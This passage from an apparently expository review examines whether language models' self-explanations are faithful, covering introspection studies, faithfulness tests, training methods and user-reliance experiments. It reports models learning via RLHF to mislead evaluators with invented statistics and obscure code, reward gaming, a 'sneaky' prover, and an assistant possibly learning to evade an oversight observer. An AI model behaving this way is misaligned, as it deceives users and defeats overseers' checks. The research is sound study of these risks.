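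The same table is good evidence for a weaker version of Sarkar's view. The other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Another capable model that saw only the question and the answer could therefore have provided most of what a predictor learns from a self-explanation.

Even the small remainder may not come from introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgments about language in which models' apparent advantage in reporting on themselves came largely from similarity. A model resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so it can predict its own behaviour well for the same reason that a very similar model could. Mayne and colleagues took their replacement explanations from different model families, so their results do not rule this out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model could predict its own behaviour by working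 out what it would answer and basing the prediction on that, without any insight into why it would answer that way.

The same paper describes an experiment that is harder to dismiss. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different features, then asked the models in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered. The models could not see their earlier choices or work out the weights from common sense, since the weights were random. The fine-tuned models could still report their weights, while ordinary models' guesses were unrelated to the actual weights. Fine-tuning may have stored the weights as a fact that the models could recall, but even then their reports about themselves were informative.

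The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions another negative result, in which models were no better at judging how random their own sampling was than at judging other models' sampling. Sarkar's title is too strong if it means that self-explanations never carry information about the model, but it is still a valid warning about what a user may assume from any single explanation.

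### Faithfulness or consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests measure self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. A model could use different parameters to choose an answer and to explain it, and the answer and explanation could still agree in every test. Someone might even have trained a deceptive model to pass the tests. They therefore regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

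They also applied eight existing tests to 11 models on the same data, with 100 items per task, and found that the tests gave conflicting results. The table gives, for six of the tests, the share of e-SNLI explanations that passed. The last four tests alter the reasoning that comes before the answer. Rewording the reasoning should not change the answer, but the other three alterations should.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | Mistral 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
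|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| Hints | 1% | 47% | 100% |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 53% | 32% | 0% |
| Replacing it with dots | 57% | 38% | 0% |
| Adding a mistake | 58% | 26% | 0% |
| Rewording it | 47% | 59% | 100% |

GPT-2 is a weak model from 2019 whose answers hardly respond to any of these changes. It therefore gets full marks on tests that reward a stable answer and none on tests that reward a changed one, so its scores can't be used to judge its explanations.

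Parcalabescu and Frank propose an alternative that does not alter the input by hand. They estimate how much each word of the input contributes to the answer, by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the answer's probability changes. They do the same for each word of the explanation and take the average. This gives two lists of contributions, c(answer) and c(explanation), and their measure, CC-SHAP, is the similarity between them:

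CC-SHAP = cos(c(answer), c(explanation))

The result is 1 if the answer and the explanation depend on the input in the same way, and −1 if they depend on it in opposite ways. On e-SNLI, explanations written after the answer scored between −0.11 and 0.18, so there was little similarity in how the answers and explanations depended on the input.

This looks more closely at how the model uses its input, but Parcalabescu and Frank note that it still measures consistency. An explanation can depend on the same words that influenced the decision and still misdescribe their effect. For example, GPT-5.2's explanation of the driving dilemma might have depended heavily on the words "men" and "women" without mentioning their influence.

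However, the term "self-consistency" is too weak for the better tests, which do much more than check that two statements agree. When researchers insert a word and the model's answer changes, they learn something about what causes its answers without relying on the model's own account. They can then check whether the explanation fits that result. A match does not show that the explanation and the answer came from the same process, but it may be enough for a user who wants to know whether age affects a diagnosis.

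*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can change a model's decision, and that a model may decide differently each time. If a test runs each question only once, this variation can look like unfaithfulness. Repeating the questions, as Mayne and colleagues did for two models, at least shows how large the problem is.

### Whether better scores on one test carry over to others

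If the tests all measured the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a method called FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Their tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, so they do not include Phi-CCT or NSG.

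Four of the tests alter the trace as Parcalabescu and Frank did, and a fifth is CC-SHAP. In the sixth, researchers train the model to forget the knowledge in one step of the trace, then check whether its answer changes. If it does, the answer presumably depended on that knowledge.

For each question, the researchers had a model write several traces and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either on the best-scoring trace or to prefer that trace to the worst-scoring one. They did this for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and measured the results with all the tests.

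| Test used in training | Tests used afterwards | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One way of tampering with the trace | The other three ways | 96 of 144 |
| One way of tampering with the trace | Forgetting | 40 of 48 |
| Forgetting | Tampering with the trace, and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

Gains carried over more often than not, so the tests have something in common. But random variation alone would make about half of the cases look like improvements, so the first row is weak evidence of this. Training against added mistakes made scores for rewording worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores well on the rewording test by giving the same answer after a change, but scores well on the others by being sensitive to changes.

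The forgetting test was the most reliable one to train on, but it covers only knowledge that the trace states. It also does not work well for mathematics or code, where forgetting a number or an operator could damage unrelated calculations. Across all the tests, the average improvement was only 0.013 or 0.020, depending on the training method, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

Nobody has a record of a language model's true reasoning to compare the six tests with, so Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of them is valid. Tasks with known rules come closest to providing such a record. For example, when Cahlik and colleagues flipped decisions in their models' reasoning, they knew what the explanations ought to contain. For ordinary questions, a claim that a model has become more faithful should name the test used, because another test may well give a different result.

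## Rewarding a model for its explanations

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make explanations worse, as it did with the maze models' traces. Developers can also score the explanation, but they get very different explanations depending on whether they reward the model for reporting what influenced its answer, for convincing people, or for writing something people can check quickly.

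### Rewarding mentions of what mattered

Cheah and colleagues turned the word-insertion test into a reward for each explanation:

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. In the example of Jordan, who "secretly" stayed late, the model should mention "secretly" only if that word changed its answer. Nobody has to write a correct explanation for this to work. But a word that sways one model may not affect another, so each model needs its own training data.

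The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations. Some insertions were single words, such as an adverb before a verb, and others were hints, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half of the insertions in the data changed the model's answer, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would get an average reward of only 0.5.

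They also tried supervised fine-tuning on a simpler task, saying yes or no to whether an insertion changed the model's answer. The table shows how well these yes-or-no answers correlated with the insertions' actual influence. The last column shows Phi-CCT, the correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the explanation mentions it, after reinforcement learning.

| Model and insertion | Yes or no, before training | Yes or no, after supervised training | Explanations, after reinforcement learning |
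|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single words | −0.013 | 0.537 | 0.536 |
| Qwen, single words | 0.110 | 0.552 | 0.404 |
| Llama, hints | 0.036 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.032 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

Supervised training taught the models to detect influences but not to state them. They often gave generic explanations, such as that the word did not affect their decision. Reinforcement learning raised Phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on datasets they had not trained on.

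The scores for hints in the last two columns are identical to three decimal places, and the paper also gives 0.691 as the best score on new datasets for both kinds of training. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The abstract lists 0.664 and 0.691 as results of reinforcement learning.

If a model omits influential insertions at the same rate as it mentions uninfluential ones, a score of 0.664 on balanced data means that mention and influence agree in about 83% of cases. With the same error rates, the score would be only about 0.20 if 1.4% of insertions were influential, as Siegel and colleagues found for one model.

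Training on one kind of insertion barely carried over to the other. Llama trained on single words scored 0.178 on hints, which corresponds to agreement in about 59% of cases. Llama trained on hints showed no similar effect on single words, and Qwen showed none in either direction. Because an odd adverb and a teacher's opinion have little in common, Cheah and colleagues suggest that Llama may have learned part of a general rule about disclosing influences, but one weak result out of four is little support for this.

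They also checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model could copy large parts of the question into its explanation to make sure it mentions the insertion, but they found no significant increase in copying. It could also write less to avoid mentioning irrelevant words, and the explanations did become shorter, especially those that left out the insertion. Shorter explanations are more precise by the test's standard, but they may omit context that is useful to a reader.

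### Supervised training on the explanation itself

Cheah and colleagues trained their supervised models to answer yes or no, and the others to write explanations. The difference between them may therefore come from the task rather than the training method, so the comparison does not show that supervised training cannot teach disclosure.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had some success with supervised training on the explanations themselves. They estimated the influence of each word w in an input x as

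I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

where ŷ is the model's answer. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the most influential word might be "hate". They then trained the model to name the most influential word when asked. In other versions, it learned to blank out that word or to replace it with one that would change the answer.

An explanation passes the test if making the edit it describes changes the model's answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model classifying tweets, rewarding explanations raised the share that passed from 14.0% to 25.5% when the task was to name the word and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it was to replace the word. Training on correct labels instead had little effect or made the explanations worse.

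The first result is better than it looks, because often no single word decides the answer, and even the training examples for naming the word passed only 30.4% of the time. Training on one format also tended to help in the others, but only naming the word reliably helped on new tasks. After training on tweets, the model's score for this format rose by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI. Still, these explanations are one word long, and constructing a faithful paragraph for a model to imitate is much harder.

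### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour. Cheah and colleagues made their records of which insertions mattered before training and did not update them, so some may have become wrong. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the models' answers shifting to fit the old records.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether outdated records teach a model to describe its former self. They trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer would change if a hint were removed, and to what. The training minimised

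L = L(explanation) + λ L(behaviour)

where the second term penalises the model for answering ordinary questions differently from the original model. The answers drifted somewhat anyway.

Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it. The explanation in the training text is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer. In cases like this, where the original and current behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in Reddit posts and 63% for refusing requests. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better.

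In another experiment, Guo and colleagues updated the training explanations at every step but deliberately made some of them wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60%. However, it persisted when Qwen was trained on explanations of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, only 53% of which agreed with those for Qwen. The 70% threshold therefore probably depends on the kind of error. Training on the Llama explanations did reduce the share of Qwen's explanations that matched its own behaviour, from 88% to 69%.

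The models could also explain behaviour they had acquired separately. Guo and colleagues taught one model to answer nonsense questions about invented things, without any explanations of those answers. It still described the effect of hints on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time.

These results make outdated training data less of a worry, but Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far their models' answers drifted. Guo and colleagues trained each model on one kind of cue and had it answer in a fixed form, so they did not test whether an ordinary paragraph of explanation would match a model's behaviour as closely.

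### Learning from naturally occurring mistakes

Planted hints are convenient because researchers know in advance what might have influenced the model's answer. But a model can get better at reporting hints without getting better at explaining anything else. *Would this change your answer?* cites an earlier method that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

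The paper introduces CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in real conversations and investigates it. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model picks out something odd in them. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names evidently caused the error, since only one response in 30 was wrong after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

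The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two Qwen models. Each model saw one of its own responses and a proposed edit, and learned to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. On new investigations, both models performed almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which were not in their training data.

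They then trained the models to write open-ended explanations, using the agent's reports as examples. In a test of the models, users gave their opinion of someone's conduct before asking for the model's verdict. The table shows how often models with each kind of training reported that the opinion had influenced the verdict.

| Model and training | When the opinion mattered | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
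| Qwen3-8B, before training (yes or no) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on yes or no | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on open-ended explanations | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained on yes or no | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained on open-ended explanations | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model learned to answer yes-or-no questions quite accurately, but its open-ended explanations cited the user's opinion almost regardless of whether that opinion had mattered. The larger model's explanations were somewhat informative. In the investigations of real conversations, the trained models often made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and the explanations misled strong predictors because many of these claims were wrong.

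Part of the problem is the training text. Each of the agent's reports is a language model's interpretation of the measured effects of several edits, and the researchers expect many reports to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes. They also tried using a language model to grade the explanations, but found it unreliable because explanations often came close to the right cause without matching it. Anyone rewarding open-ended explanations for correctness would have the same difficulty.

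### Reading the model's activations instead

If a model does not explain itself reliably, another program might be able to extract the explanation from its activations. The CHIVE researchers tested three tools for this. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. They had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether edits to a prompt would change Gemma's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one of the tools.

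None of the tools helped. The researchers measured the chance that Claude would rate an edit that mattered above one that did not, where random guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro did noticeably worse with two of the tools.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in its instructions. The natural-language autoencoder's output mentioned famous streamers, which wrongly suggested to Claude that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer itself.

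These tools had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models, where the activations often contain something obviously out of place. Ordinary mistakes don't seem to produce anything similar. In a summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They add that the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader.

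*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a different approach that gives the model a separate role for answering questions about itself. This "observer" uses the same parameters as the assistant but refers to it in the third person. In one of its training tasks, the observer estimates the probability p that the assistant will show some behaviour after an edit to the prompt. The reward increases as (p − q)² decreases, where q is the measured rate, so exaggerated confidence lowers the reward.

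On five tests of misconduct, such as flattering users or falsely claiming to have run code, the observer's average score was 0.907 on the same scale, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that sharing the assistant's parameters helps, although the CHIVE researchers found no such advantage. The observer scored best when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823. The tests covered only yes-or-no judgments, so they do not show whether the observer's written explanations are accurate.

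Penalising a model for the reasons it states can teach it to omit them. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

### Rewarding approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate people's judgments and then scores the chatbot's responses. When a response argues for an answer, RLHF rewards the argument for being plausible.

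*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

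The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Before training | After training |
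|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became more convincing, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not simply putting in less effort.

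Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, they were more consistent and their mistakes were subtler. One argument about the funding of open-access journals included invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason for accepting it. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones were more likely to pass the evaluators' tests.

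Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The size of the effect probably depends on the conditions. The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes, but people often spend less than three minutes reading a chatbot's explanation. The result also makes raters' preference for fluent text more worrying. That preference distorted the comparisons between human and model explanations, and in RLHF a model can learn to exploit it.

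### Rewarding ease of checking

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee readable explanations either. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote solutions that were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

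To keep solutions easy to check, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely they are to be right. The prover should always get high scores, but with correct solutions in the half of its attempts where its role is "helpful" and with wrong solutions in the half where its role is "sneaky".

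The ideal outcome has two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write. The researchers tried only to get closer to both.

Each round has two stages. First, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers. Then the prover trains against this verifier. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average for that problem and role, the reward is

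R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role
R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not
R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

For example, suppose a helpful prover writes a wrong solution with a V′ of 2 and a correct one with a V′ of 1. The rewards are −2 and 1, so the convincing mistake gets a heavy penalty. In the sneaky role, the prover would earn 2 and −1 for the same solutions. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions and learns to catch such mistakes.

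The prover, in its sneaky role, supplies the subtle errors that the verifier needs to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only on the verifier's score, much as RLHF rewards approval. The accuracy of these provers fell below 20% against some of the early verifiers, but verifiers from later rounds were harder to fool.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. Encouragingly, training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check, even though nobody had trained the verifier to imitate human readers.

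The method worked when the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation to train as the prover. With a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to judge the solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

The helpful prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method also needs problems with known answers, because without them nobody can tell which solutions should earn the helpful prover a reward. The later *DeepSeekMath-V2* also trains a writer against a grader, but it rewards proofs for being sound rather than easy to check.

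Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the tax by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate solution for people to check. Bhambri and colleagues propose something similar for reasoning traces. The approach suits mathematics, where a correct solution is valuable no matter how the model found it, but it would not help users who want to know what determined the model's answer.

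## How explanations affect the people who rely on them

Camburu and colleagues argued in 2018 that users could read an explanation and judge whether to trust a decision. To test this, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers from a model, with and without explanations. They then count how often people accept wrong answers (overreliance) and reject right ones (underreliance).

Suppose a model is right with probability a, and people accept a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. The share of answers they judge correctly is

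A = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

An explanation that only persuades people raises r and w together. If both rise by d, A changes by (2a − 1)d. If a model is right 90% of the time, making people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer makes their judgments 8 points more accurate, although they have become no better at spotting mistakes. If the model is right half the time, the same increase in acceptance doesn't change their accuracy. A good study therefore includes many wrong answers and reports results for right and wrong answers separately.

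### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, including Camburu, ran a test of this kind with 85 doctors and medical students. The participants had learned to read chest X-rays but did not specialize in it, so they could benefit from advice and had some ability to question it.

Each participant examined 80 X-rays. For each one, a model suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. As an incentive to concentrate, the best-performing fifth of participants earned double pay.

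Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map, and with both. The written explanations came from a model trained on MIMIC-NLE, the collection of sentences from radiologists' reports. The heat map coloured the areas of the image that had most influenced the suggestion. Participants believed they were working with four different models, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions.

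Text explanations alone led participants to rely too much on the model. When the model's suggestion was wrong, participants' accuracy was 7.3 points lower with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points lower than with a heat map alone. They agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when they had only text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation. Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions, because participants with only text also accepted more correct suggestions, which roughly offset the additional wrong ones they accepted.

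Participants seem to have read the text, since they took an average of 42.8 seconds per X-ray with it and 36.0 seconds with the suggestion alone. On average, they ranked text alone the best of the four conditions and heat maps alone the worst. They also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### When the advice and the explanation disagree

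Three radiologists rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information they contained. This rating is separate from whether the suggestion was right, since an explanation might accurately describe a shadow in the lower left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. The rating also doesn't measure faithfulness, because the radiologists compared the explanation with the X-ray, not with the model's decision process.

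Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the four possible combinations.

| | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| Higher-rated explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

A revealing explanation helps because readers can tell from its mistakes that the suggestion may be wrong. In one case, the model wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and participants who saw the poor explanations were more accurate than those who saw only the suggestion. A misleading explanation makes readers more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. When the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave a highly rated explanation, more participants agreed with it. Across all the misleading cases, participants given text explanations alone were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong suggestion than those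 given no explanation.

In the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matches that of the suggestion, participants were most accurate when they saw both text and a heat map. Their accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone. Accuracy in these cases, as estimated by the statistical model, was 76.5% with text alone and therefore about 84% with the combination.

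In the confusing and misleading cases, explanations tended to lower accuracy. It fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with heat maps and text together, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps and 5.7 points more accurate than those with both. They were more willing to accept a suggestion despite a bad argument for it, and in those cases accepting was correct.

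A hospital cannot choose to show explanations only when they match the suggestion, because it would already have to know whether the suggestion was right. Developers can try to make explanations fail visibly when the answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, which highlights punctuation whenever it makes a mistake, is an extreme example. The model in the X-ray study instead chose a finding, then wrote a sentence in a radiologist's style to support it, so even a wrong finding could come with a fluent and confident explanation.

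### Arguments for and against an answer

If one-sided arguments persuade people too easily, giving them both sides might help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves.

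Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. One group saw only the answer. The other groups each also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation supporting the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the supporting explanations and the arguments after R1 had answered.

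Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This can be used to calculate a different measure, the share of wrong answers that people accept. In the group that saw only the answer, participants accepted 57.3% of answers, and 47.3% of those were wrong, so accepted wrong answers made up 27.1% of all answers (0.573 × 0.473). Since half of all answers were wrong, participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for the other groups gives the third column below.

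| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

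In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer. Yet they write that reasoning traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote and suggest that participants without an explanation knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones, which would mean the explanations helped.

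The claim is more reasonable if it refers to the share of wrong answers that participants accepted, which supporting explanations raised from 54.2% to 58.0%. Even then, the claim does not hold for reasoning traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues describe traces as persuasive but not informative, yet a text that only persuaded people would have raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

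They also say that only the arguments for and against led participants to both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. According to the table, summaries also had both effects, though smaller.

The evidence for all of these differences is weak, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgment were independent, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 7 points. Showing both sides reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which could easily be chance. Supporting explanations increased it by only about half a standard error.

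Showing both sides is still a promising format, and participants accepted wrong answers least often with it. Reasoning traces led to equally many correct judgments, so the choice between them depends on whether accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. It also depends on how often the model is right. If the model were right 90% of the time and participants still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with both sides, compared with 90% if they accepted everything. People would probably trust the model more if they knew it was that accurate, but a format that encourages doubt still suits an unreliable model better than a reliable one.

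Participants' prior knowledge may also matter. When they said they might be able to solve a problem with more time, 64.0% of their judgments were correct with arguments on both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the answer, the figures were 61.5% and 80.0%. The last two figures come from very few responses, so they are only weak evidence that seeing arguments on both sides can lead people to abandon a correct judgment.

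### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often choose to overrely on a model to save effort. A person can solve the problem alone, use the explanation to check the model's answer, or accept the answer without checking. If checking takes about as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem.

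In a simplified version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if

(1 − a)B > c

where a is the probability that the model is right, B is the value of a correct answer and c is the cost of checking. This assumes that a check always finds and corrects a mistake. For example, if the model is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother.

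Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with about 80% accuracy. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

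The highlighted path reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 × 50 cells but made no clear difference on mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 cells. This fits the theory, because solving a large maze alone is hard and following a highlighted path is much easier. Overreliance also fell when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

Another experiment used written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", instead of a highlighted path. The path was the same, but readers had to keep their place in the text while tracing the route with their eyes. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlights on both medium and large mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference in overreliance between written directions and no explanation.

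This is only a limited comparison of prose and highlights, because the written version listed moves without reasons and a maze is ideally suited to a picture. For the e-SNLI item about the stick, highlighting a few words would not make the argument easier to check than the worker's sentence does. The theory predicts that e-SNLI explanations in any format would do little to reduce overreliance, because readers can compare two short captions about as quickly as they can read an explanation.

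It also suggests why text and heat maps might work well together on X-rays. When a sentence mentions a shadow, the doctor still has to find it, and a heat map narrows the search. If the coloured area does not contain what the sentence describes, the doctor has a reason for doubt. Kayser and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, but the experiment was small and exploratory. A program that can detect an illegal move could simply reject the answer, so the result is useful mainly as evidence that people do not follow a model when they can plainly see it is wrong.

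Presenting a language model's reasoning interactively can help people check it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compares plain-text reasoning with three interactive formats. People judged the reasoning correctly 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive graph. They identified the exact step containing an error 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the graph.

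### Sources and contradictions

People can check a maze solution using the maze alone, but they usually need outside information to check the answer to a factual question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

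The last column below is the average of participants' accuracy on questions that Theta got right and on those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

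Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers less than explanations did, but reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The figures therefore exaggerate how often people would accept a typical wrong answer.

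Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may arise because more careful participants clicked more often. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of everything language models cite.

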